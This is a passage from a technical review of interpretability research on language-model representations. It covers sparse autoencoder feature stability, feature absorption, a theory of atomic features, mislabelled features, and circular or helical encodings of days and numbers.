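Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature and scored how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. Shared features scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words.

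The amount of overlap depends on the training method. It fell as SAEs had more features or more active features per input, and rose with longer training. SAEs that penalised the sum of feature strengths agreed better than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs of that kind, trained on GPT-2, had found over 90% agreement. The 30% overlap is therefore not a property of Llama itself. Still, a researcher who trains one large TopK SAE should expect another run to yield a substantially different list of features.

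Some of this disagreement may matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Most of the unstable features were rarely active, responded to surface forms of the text and had little effect individually. In artificial data where the true features were known, some true features occupied several dimensions. SAEs with different seeds found the same subspace for such a feature but divided it into different directions. A network can therefore represent an attribute in a consistent subspace even though no single SAE feature for it reappears when the SAE is retrained.

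Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its contents. Features can "split", so that a larger SAE has several narrow features where a smaller one had a broad feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites the example of a feature for base64 text that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs provide canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (its features cannot be divided further). They tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. An added feature that reduced the reconstruction error carried information the smaller SAE had missed. If the error increased, the feature duplicated information the smaller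 SAE already represented. They found features of both kinds, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete, and the larger ones used part of their extra capacity to represent the same information differently.

Researchers tested whether SAE features were atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE decomposed a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. These resembled features that smaller SAEs had learned directly. In such cases, the larger dictionary had replaced reusable features with a feature for one particular combination of them.

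Leask and colleagues use an example with three colours and three shapes to explain how sparsity can lead an SAE to learn combinations of attributes as single features. They assume that the network represents each object as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. A small SAE might have six features, one per colour and one per shape, and use two of them for a blue square. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination and use only one at a time. Both reconstruct the vectors perfectly, but the second has fewer active features, so it does better on the training objective. A "blue square" feature in an SAE is therefore no evidence that the network itself represents blue squares as a unit.

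### A feature that skips some of its cases

Sparsity can also make a feature unreliable even though it looks general. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied the first letter of a word, because the correct answers are known. Suppose a network has two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "starts with S" and one for the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, the network's vector for the word contains the sum of the two.

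An SAE with these two directions needs both features for "short", each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. If it replaced the second direction with one halfway between the two, it could represent "short" with that feature alone, at a strength of 1.41. The rebuilt vector would be the same and the penalty lower, but the "starts with S" feature would have to stay off for "short" while still turning on for "sand" and "silver". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the narrow feature has absorbed part of the broad one.

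They confirmed the cause with an artificial data set of four features in 50 dimensions. An SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one could occur only together with another, the SAE merged those two in the way just described but recovered the other two perfectly.

The same thing happened with Gemma-2-2B. One SAE had a feature that detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). The feature did not respond to "short", although a linear probe classified the word correctly and the model could name the word's first letter. A feature for "short" responded instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount along the probe's direction. Switching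 it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the answer, but had no significant effect once Chanin and colleagues had removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's.

So Gemma used a common direction for S on "short", even though the SAE's general feature did not activate on that word. The dependence on context came from the SAE, not the network. Someone who inspected only the SAE feature might conclude that the model represents the first letter of "short" in a special way.

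Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and no SAE feature matched the linear probes. They regard ordinary splitting as much less harmful. Another SAE, for example, had separate features for lowercase and capital L, which a researcher can easily find and combine. With absorption, the cases a feature misses look arbitrary, and a researcher can't identify them from the examples on which it is active. This would be a serious defect in a safety monitor that relied on a feature that seemed to track deception.

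### The atomic theory

The failures so far concern what SAEs learn, so the network may still have a fixed set of parts that a better SAE could find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who also derived the storage limits above, argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that it does, and that large enough SAEs find more and more of these parts.

Peng and colleagues assume an additive model, $f(x)=A\,z(x)$, with $M$ directions of length 1, which they call atoms. For every input $x$, $z(x)$ has no negative entries and at most $K$ non-zero entries. They also assume a fixed $\gamma>0$ such that $\lVert Av\rVert\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. This ensures that two different lists of up to $K$ active features cannot produce the same vector. If they did, $A$ would map their difference, which is non-zero and has at most $2K$ non-zero entries, to zero,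 violating the inequality.

The uniqueness theorem says when no other dictionary would do as well. It requires richness: for every choice of $K$ atoms, there must be inputs built from just those atoms, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Suppose a rival dictionary also satisfies the second condition and reproduces $f$ exactly. The theorem then rules out most ways of competing with the atoms:

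- The rival cannot manage with fewer than $K$ active features per input.
- If it has $M$ features and uses at most $K$ at a time, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than $M$ features, it must use at least $2K$ of them for some input.

Peng and colleagues give the analogy of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word as long as the two appear together. To describe a tree on its own, this person would need "sidewalktree" plus a second word meaning "no sidewalk". That vocabulary is no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", which can describe a tree on its own in one word.

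Richness is a strong condition to impose on language. Some atoms plausibly exclude each other, such as "entirely in English" and "entirely in French", and some imply others, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Inputs then can't provide every combination of atoms. If $K$ is 2 or more, the condition also requires infinitely many inputs, since a finite number of points always fits on finitely many lines. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case. It also assumes that the dictionary reproduces every activation vector exactly, which no real SAE does.

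The theorem that Peng and colleagues test covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. They call it the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in the SAE's training data on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. If a dictionary of $m$ features has an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it recovers every atom with

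$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

An atom is recovered when one learned direction nearly matches the atom's direction and one learned feature is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ depends on how close the match must be, but not on $m$ or $M$. The theorem assumes that the dictionary uses the right number of active features, $K$, and that no atom is always active when another is.

In a hypothetical example, $C$ is 2 and there are six atoms, two of which are active on each input. The atoms are active on 80%, 60%, 40%, 10%, 5% and 5% of inputs.

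| Features in the dictionary | $T(m)$ | An atom must be active on at least | Atoms guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 120% | none |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 3 |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 3 |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 4 |

A larger dictionary contains the atoms that a smaller one is guaranteed to learn, plus less common ones. The theorem covers only three of the features in the four-feature dictionary, so the fourth might differ between training runs. That would explain much of the seed dependence, and it fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features are rarely active.

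### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues drew three predictions from the theory and tested them on two text embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million embeddings.

The first prediction is that features in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones. Peng and colleagues matched the directions of each SAE one to one with those of every larger SAE, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger SAEs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that features only split into narrower ones. The shares were lower at other sizes, with 59% for Gemini and 51% for Nemotron at 512 features, and 48% and 39% at 32,768. As the theory predicts, common features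 persisted more often than rare ones, although this pattern was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

The directions an SAE learned still depended on its seed. Two Gemini SAEs of the same size trained with different seeds shared 91.8% of their directions at 512 features, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose found the same decline with size, although their stricter criterion makes the exact figures hard to compare. A larger SAE contains almost as many of a 32,768-feature SAE's directions as a second SAE of that size does.

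The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections, one containing the data sets based on Wikipedia and another containing the rest. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched across collections, while at most 15% of principal components did, and usually almost none.

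The SAE result is informative, but principal components are a rather weak baseline. Several of them may have nearly equal variance, and a slight change in the data can then rotate them into different directions within the same subspace. Their low score does show that similar data don't automatically produce matching directions. It would be more useful to know how many SAE features match when only the seed changes at this size, because a change of data could leave at most that many intact.

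The third prediction is that large SAEs will recover both attributes in pairs like "short" and "starts with S", where the narrow attribute (the child) implies the broad one (the parent). Peng and colleagues tested this on the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. For each category, they picked the single SAE feature that best identified it on half of the data and scored that feature on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest for SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features.

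For some letters, the parent feature disappeared and came back. The table shows the share of words in each of four groups that activated the best Gemini feature for "starts with a".

| Features in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues use pets as an example to explain the gap in the middle. If an SAE has room for only one feature for texts about dogs and cats, that feature will cover all pets. If it has room for two, the best choices are "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature covers pets in general. If it has room for three, it can have separate features for pet, dog and cat.

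The number of features only partly explains the dip. The SAEs with up to 4,096 features used 32 at a time, while the two largest used 128. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. However, using 128 active features also lowered the share of persistent directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features, from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. The theory requires a suitable value of $K$, and researchers don't yet have a settled way to find it.

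Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE was not enough to prevent absorption. The two results may be compatible. A penalty on every active feature always favors using one feature for "short" instead of two. A TopK SAE benefits from doing so only if it would otherwise need more than its $k$ active features. But the studies also used different models and inputs. Chanin and colleagues put the words in a prompt to Gemma-2-2B, while Peng and colleagues embedded each word alone. Testing the largest of these TopK SAEs on Chanin's spelling task would help to show whether the sparsity method or the choice of models and inputs explains the different results, but nobody has done this.

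Even where parent and child both reappear, the theory does not fix the child's direction. If a text about a dog activates "pet" with strength $z_p$ and "dog" with strength $z_d$, then for any $\lambda\ge 0$

$$z_p\,a_p+z_d\,a_d=(z_p+\lambda z_d)\,a_p+z_d\,(a_d-\lambda a_p)$$

The features on the right are active on exactly the same texts as those on the left, so both versions detect dogs equally well. But the direction for "dog" on the right has some "pet" subtracted from it, so adding it to the representation of a new text would have a different effect. A dictionary that correctly identifies when a feature is active therefore may not provide a clean way to change that feature.

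### What a stable feature could stand for

The three predictions mostly held, which is the best evidence so far that SAEs find something beyond the accidents of their training. How much this confirms the theory is less clear, because the theory predicts that some features will persist, but not that 70% will. If the share of inputs on which an atom is active falls as the inverse square of its rank, the theorem guarantees only that a dictionary of $m$ features will recover on the order of $\sqrt m$ atoms. For 4,096 features that is 64, ignoring constant factors, whereas about 2,900 persisted. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and report that simulated SAEs also recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

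The matching threshold is also loose enough that a feature for one attribute could match a feature for a conjunction. If the directions for red and cube are at right angles, a direction halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so a "red" feature in a small SAE could count as matched to a "red cube" feature in a larger one. Matching by activity is less prone to this error. If 10% of texts mention something red and a tenth of those mention a red cube, simple on-off features for the two would have a correlation of only 0.30. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of 0.7 between activations, 59.7% of the Gemini features and 66.4% of the Nemotron features still persisted at 4,096. These shares are not much lower than those from matching by direction, so most of the persistent features respond to much the same texts at every size.

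Even if SAEs with different seeds and sizes learn the same features, those features could represent particular combinations of attributes. The postulate allows any property of the input to be an atom, including being a red cube. If a network gave every coloured shape its own unrelated direction, the SAEs could all learn the same features for coloured shapes and none for colour alone.

The original cube-and-ball table represents the blue and red cubes as (2, 0) and (4, 0), and the blue and red balls as (0, 2) and (0, 4). A dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs each vector with one active feature. It meets every condition of the uniqueness theorem with $K=1$, so it is the only efficient dictionary for these data. Its atoms are "cube" and "ball". Colour appears only in how strongly the shape feature is active, and changing colour means moving in a different direction for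 each shape. An SAE could recover these atoms from any seed, but the representation of colour would still depend on context.

Stability therefore cannot replace the tests in the earlier sections. CLIP's vector for a red cube included an interaction, and an SAE that rebuilt CLIP's vectors accurately would need some way to represent it, so a "red cube" feature might be the right description. In Leask and colleagues' example, the same feature would be a by-product of the sparsity penalty. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to subtract the average effects of red and cube from the activations themselves and check whether anything remains.

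Peng and colleagues did find some features that work across different contexts. Their colour features respond to the same colours in text, in images and in the numerical colour codes that programmers use. They also compared the two embedding models, which different developers trained. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in each SAE (about 8%) had a counterpart in the other with a correlation of at least 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the share was 21%.

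All of this evidence comes from embedding models, which summarise a finished text for search and comparison. Peng and colleagues name the layers inside a chatbot, which also have to prepare the next word, as the natural next test. They reported no experiments that edited a feature and measured what else changed. The theory assumes the additive form, and the tests support it only indirectly, since other accounts might also predict that common features are stable.

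### When labels hide the context

Researchers usually label an SAE's features by showing a language model some of the texts on which a feature is active and asking what the texts have in common. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined such labels for Llama 3.1 8B, using published SAEs with about 32,000 features for each layer. They tested three features on single words and short phrases to see how much the surrounding words mattered.

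| Label | What activated the feature |
|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | "Coffee" in any surroundings, even among scrambled letters |
| "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" | "Coffee" weakly, and "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa" |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |

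A reader can't tell from the labels that the first feature ignores context and the third depends on it almost entirely. Someone who wanted to detect every mention of coffee could reasonably choose any of the three, but the third would miss the word whenever it appeared by itself.

A fourth feature, labelled "references to coffee", actually responded to the letters "coff", and so also to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered the model by suppressing this feature in a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Three features in different layers had this label, but they differed in where they were active and in how they changed the output.

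Layer 18 alone had five features with coffee in their labels, which splitting might explain. Researchers at Anthropic had seen a single San Francisco feature become two and then eleven as they increased an SAE from one million features to four million and then 34 million. But if the five coffee features were finer divisions of one topic, each should respond most strongly to its own part of that topic. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five lists.

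These are hand-picked examples from one family of SAEs, and Ronge and colleagues do not claim they are representative. They also found features that matched their labels well, including one for regret and sadness and one for phrases like "would have". The study therefore shows that a plausible label can be wrong about context, but not how often this happens.

A feature can also have a constant meaning when its label is wrong. The drinks feature responds to poison in a cup but not to coffee alone, which looks erratic if the feature is supposed to represent wine and coffee, but is consistent if it represents whatever somebody is drinking. Similarly, the Othello network's discs made sense once Nanda and colleagues called them "mine" and "yours". Testing whether the drinks feature represents drinking would require phrases that describe drinking without "cup of" or "drank", because a feature for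 those particular words would respond the same way to the reported phrases.

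## Days, numbers and other attributes that need more than one dimension

An SAE feature is a single direction with a strength, which suits an attribute that is either present or absent. Days of the week are harder to represent this way because they form a cycle, with Monday as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday. All seven days can be spaced like this on a circle but not on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues looked for features of this kind in language models and tested whether the models use them.

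### Features that do not split

Every plane contains two directions at right angles, so an attribute that seems to need two dimensions might really be two attributes side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ in one of two ways:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
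- The parts are never active together. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. Neither coordinate is usually inactive, because no straight line passes through more than two of the seven points. Real activations only approximate such shapes, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each feature came to splitting.

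Engels and colleagues started from SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If an SAE had only two directions in the plane of a circle, it would have to activate both for most points, so the sparsity penalty should favour many similar directions spread around the circle. The researchers therefore grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2, days, months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in circular order. Of 1,000 groups, the days ranked 9th on the combined measure of irreducibility, the years 15th and the months 28th. Few other groups were interpretable, and it is unclear whether such features are rare or the search missed them.

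### Monday plus four days

A circle suggests a simple way to add days. Number them from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day $n$ at

$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\;\sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\Big)$$

Adding four days is a rotation of four sevenths of a turn, or 205.7 degrees. This rotation takes Monday from (1, 0) to (−0.90, −0.43), which is Friday. The same rotation takes Friday to 411.4 degrees, which is equivalent to 51.4 degrees, or Tuesday, so the end of the week needs no special rule.

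Moving four days forward is the same rotation for every starting day, but the vector to add depends on the day. Going from Monday to Friday means adding (−1.90, −0.43), while going from Tuesday to Saturday means adding (−0.85, −1.76), so no single steering vector could move every day forward by four.

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

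To test whether the two larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe that predicts a position on it from the activation vector at the day's token. They then changed that position to another day's and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. When they also tried positions off the circle, Mistral's answers depended on the angle.

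The plane found by grouping SAE features worked almost as well as one fitted to these prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, the old answer's score minus the new answer's averaged −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the fitted plane. A negative difference means the new answer scored higher.

These experiments count against the claim that every attribute has a single direction. Neither of the circle's two coordinates corresponds to anything about a day that varies by itself, so they are hard to count as two separate attributes. The prompts all ask for the same kind of sum, so they can't show whether the same circle is used in every context. The interventions also don't show that the model adds by rotation. They changed the day that went into the sum, which should change the answer however the model adds.

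### Numbers on a spiral

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in the representation of numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they could approximate the activation vector for a number $a$ by

$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\;\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\;\sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\;\dots,\;\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\;\sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^\top$$

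with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine coordinates in activation space. A steadily increasing coordinate and one circle together make a spiral, or helix, and here four circles share the same increasing coordinate. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle with period 10 encodes the last digit.

Adding two numbers means adding their angles on every circle. For 6 + 8 = 14, the angles are:

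| Period | 6 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° |

To test whether GPT-J uses the spiral, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the fitted spiral vector for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation vector and 6.13 for an approximation of that vector with nine principal components. A spiral fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no causal effect, so the result isn't due to the formula's flexibility.

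They repeated the test on five other tasks. The spiral did better than principal components on subtraction and on telling odd from even, but worse on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$. They fitted a new spiral for each task, so this only partly tests reuse. Numbers could have the same kind of shape in each task but lie along different directions.

### One adding mechanism for numbers, months and days

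Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds days and months as plain numbers, then converts the sum back to a day or month. Asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not add days by rotating the seven-day circle, even though the models store days on that circle and seem to add numbers by rotation.

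They used distributed alignment search, the method from the city-editing experiments, and found that the model combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last token of the question. But their probes could not reliably find a circle of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25, which is too late for the model to have computed the sum by rotating the month circle.

Feucht and colleagues then copied the relevant part of the activations between questions. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should produce "February". These transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Copying from a question about months into an addition problem produced the predicted sum over 60% of the time, counting outputs exactly 100 too high. Questions about months with sums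 of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September. Even when the model had answered a question about months wrongly, the copied activations gave the right sum 63% of the time, so some of its errors probably arise when it converts the sum to a month.

The tasks also share neurons. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, as important for addition. Those that mattered for months and weekdays were all among the 28. Switching the 28 off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Rotation requires multiplication, since

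$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and in the calendar and clock tasks about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a quantity that depends on one input by a quantity that depends on the other.

The best evidence of reuse comes from probes that Feucht and colleagues trained only on addition. Adjusting the activations along those probes' directions changed the answers about months, weekdays and hours as predicted. The adjustment had to be ten times the normal strength, so other parts of the activations may also influence the answer. The study covers one model and only questions that require counting forwards.

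So Llama-3.1-8B represents sums in a form that several tasks share, but it does not add on the weekday or month circle. This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, because the model also has a circle at the token for the day or month. That circle would then store which day the question mentions, and another mechanism would do the arithmetic.

### Why similar values lie on a curve

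Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain such shapes by similarity. They define an attribute as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the number of days between two dates. Each value $z$ has a vector $\phi(z)$ of length 1, and the mapping from values to vectors is continuous and one-to-one. For nearby values, the cosine similarity of the vectors depends only on the distance $d$ between the values:

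$$\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big)=g\big(d(z,z')^2\big)$$

where $g$ decreases from 1 as the distance grows from zero. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For small $d$, this is approximately $-2g'(0)\,d^2$, so a short step of length $d$ in the attribute becomes a step of length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ in activation space. Adding up many short steps, Modell and colleagues proved that any path through the attribute's values and the corresponding path through activation space have lengths in this same ratio. Dates, which repeat every year, must therefore lie on a closed loop.

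The loop can bend through extra dimensions, which lets a linear readout compute more functions of a value. In Mistral, the loops for days and months look like circles in two principal components but also bend into a third.

For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For years in GPT-2, distance along the curve did not match the number of years between them, but it had a correlation of 0.99 with distance on the scale $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is GPT-2's release year. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A model could plausibly distinguish recent years more finely, but Modell and colleagues chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. The theorem also assumes that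 cosine similarity follows distance and does not explain why training should produce that relationship.

### Seven days in thousands of sentences

If an attribute has only seven values, this theory predicts seven points with nothing between them. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that Mistral's circle is continuous, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) found that adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

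The small movement also had almost no effect on the time the model predicted. When Gupta and colleagues steered the day halfway towards its neighbour in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same length along the direction that separates early from late, which lies outside the plane of the ring, changed it by one to two hours.

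When Gupta and colleagues moved a day's representation around the ring at layer 2, the later activations changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported that positions on the ring closely matched the model's output probabilities, but those experiments steered near the output, where Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes. The days therefore seem to be seven states arranged in a circle, and the arcs between them may not represent anything.

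Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement is the same in different contexts. They took 32,799 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and replaced that weekday with each of the other six, which gave seven vectors per context. Across contexts, the vectors for any one day typically lay 0.65 times the ring's radius from their centre. After the researchers subtracted each context's average over the seven days, this distance fell to 0.23. If each day had moved independently, it would have fallen only to about 0.60. Changing the context therefore mostly moved all seven days together and hardly rotated the ring, as the additive model predicts.

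This is good evidence that the same ring appears in many contexts, though the researchers read the activations at the weekday's own token, where the ring is easiest to find. A transformer adds each layer's output to the vector from the layer before, so the word's initial contribution remains part of the sum and may explain some of the agreement. The excerpts are also short. But the ring appears to survive a stronger test too, since the usual circle of weekdays stayed in place when Park, Lee and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a long text with the days in a scrambled order.

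### How SAEs cover a curve

An SAE can represent a circle in several ways. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so two directions cover only the wedge between them, but three directions 120 degrees apart cover the whole plane with at most two features active at a time. With seven directions, one for each day, only one feature needs to be active at a time. The three-direction and seven-direction versions both reconstruct the seven days exactly. The seven-direction version is sparser, but a list of its features does not show that they belong together.

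Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, formalised the difference. An SAE captures a manifold if some small, fixed group of features $S$ reconstructs every point $x$ on it:

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S}z_i(x)\,D_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $D_i$ is its direction and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The limit on the group's size depends on how many dimensions the manifold occupies. Capture can fail through shattering, where each part of the manifold has its own features with almost no overlap, or through dilution, where many features overlap but no small group reconstructs the whole.

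Bhalla and colleagues first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. The shapes shattered when fewer features could be active and became diluted when more could.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For attributes such as temperature, colour and age, they selected the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's variation these explained. The explained variation kept rising as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. Individual features covered small, overlapping stretches of a curve. Some features for years responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

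Engels and colleagues grouped features by comparing the features' directions. This failed for days, colours and temperature in Llama, since features for neighbouring parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with an Ising model, a statistical model of which features are active together. It assigns each pair of features a coupling, after allowing for how often each is active by itself. The coupling is positive for features that tend to be active together and strongly negative for features that are active on different parts of the same curve. The method also found a new manifold, for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. But the comparison with other methods used only three features for each of three attributes, and Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping features after training as an unreliable workaround.

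If Gupta and colleagues are right that the arcs are empty, a feature per day may even be the better description of days of the week. The criticism of SAEs is more convincing for temperature or colour, which have meaningful intermediate values. But each feature could still respond to the same range of temperatures in every text, so dividing an attribute this way does not make it depend on context.

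### Dictionaries of subspaces

A block-sparse featurizer learns small groups of directions, called blocks, in place of single ones. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, rebuild an activation vector as

$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S}z_g\,D_g$$

where $S$ is the set of active blocks, $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ numbers, which can be negative. In two of their three versions, the method keeps the $k$ blocks for which $z_g$ is longest. The length of $z_g$ then determines whether a block is active, and its direction gives a position within the block. A circle of days can fit in one block, with the same block active for all seven.

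On artificial mixtures of known shapes, the block that best matched each shape explained 93 to 97% of its variation on average, compared with about 53% for an SAE. On DINOv3, an image model, blocks gave a shorter description of the activations than an SAE did for the same accuracy, and the typical block used two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, an older image model, Fel and colleagues found that a well-known set of curve-detecting neurons all read from a single manifold.

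An independent test by Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, was less favourable to blocks but still showed an advantage. It used 128 artificial features, half of them straight and half curved. On average, blocks explained 77% of a feature's variation and an SAE explained 36%. Grouping the SAE's features afterwards raised its score to 65%. When the artificial features tended to occur together, the grouped score was only 59%, but the blocks were unaffected. Across ten training runs with different seeds, each feature had a block to itself at least once, but many were split between two blocks in other runs. Making overlapping blocks compete during training raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

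Blocks can also combine things that should be separate. Jerpelea and Ananthram found three-dimensional blocks containing up to three unrelated straight features, and *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) reports learned groups that respond to unrelated regions of images. A three-dimensional block is therefore not evidence of a three-dimensional attribute. One still has to check whether its contents split in the way Engels and colleagues defined.

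Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks for colour, position and shape in the image models DINOv3 and CLIP by varying these attributes in synthetic pictures. Most features in real photographs were spread over several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect. Reconstruction scores do not measure whether red has the same position in a colour block for a cube and a ball. To test that, one could compare the positions of red cubes and red balls within the block, then try to move both to blue with the same edit.

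## What principal components and simplified models leave out

A method can get a high reconstruction score and still lose important information, because the score depends mostly on the parts of the vectors that vary most. Researchers often keep only those parts, by plotting two or three principal components or replacing similar vectors with their average, and then treat an explanation of the simplified version as an explanation of the network. This works as long as the discarded parts don't affect the network's output, but parts that have no effect on one set of inputs can be important on another.

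### Matching brackets

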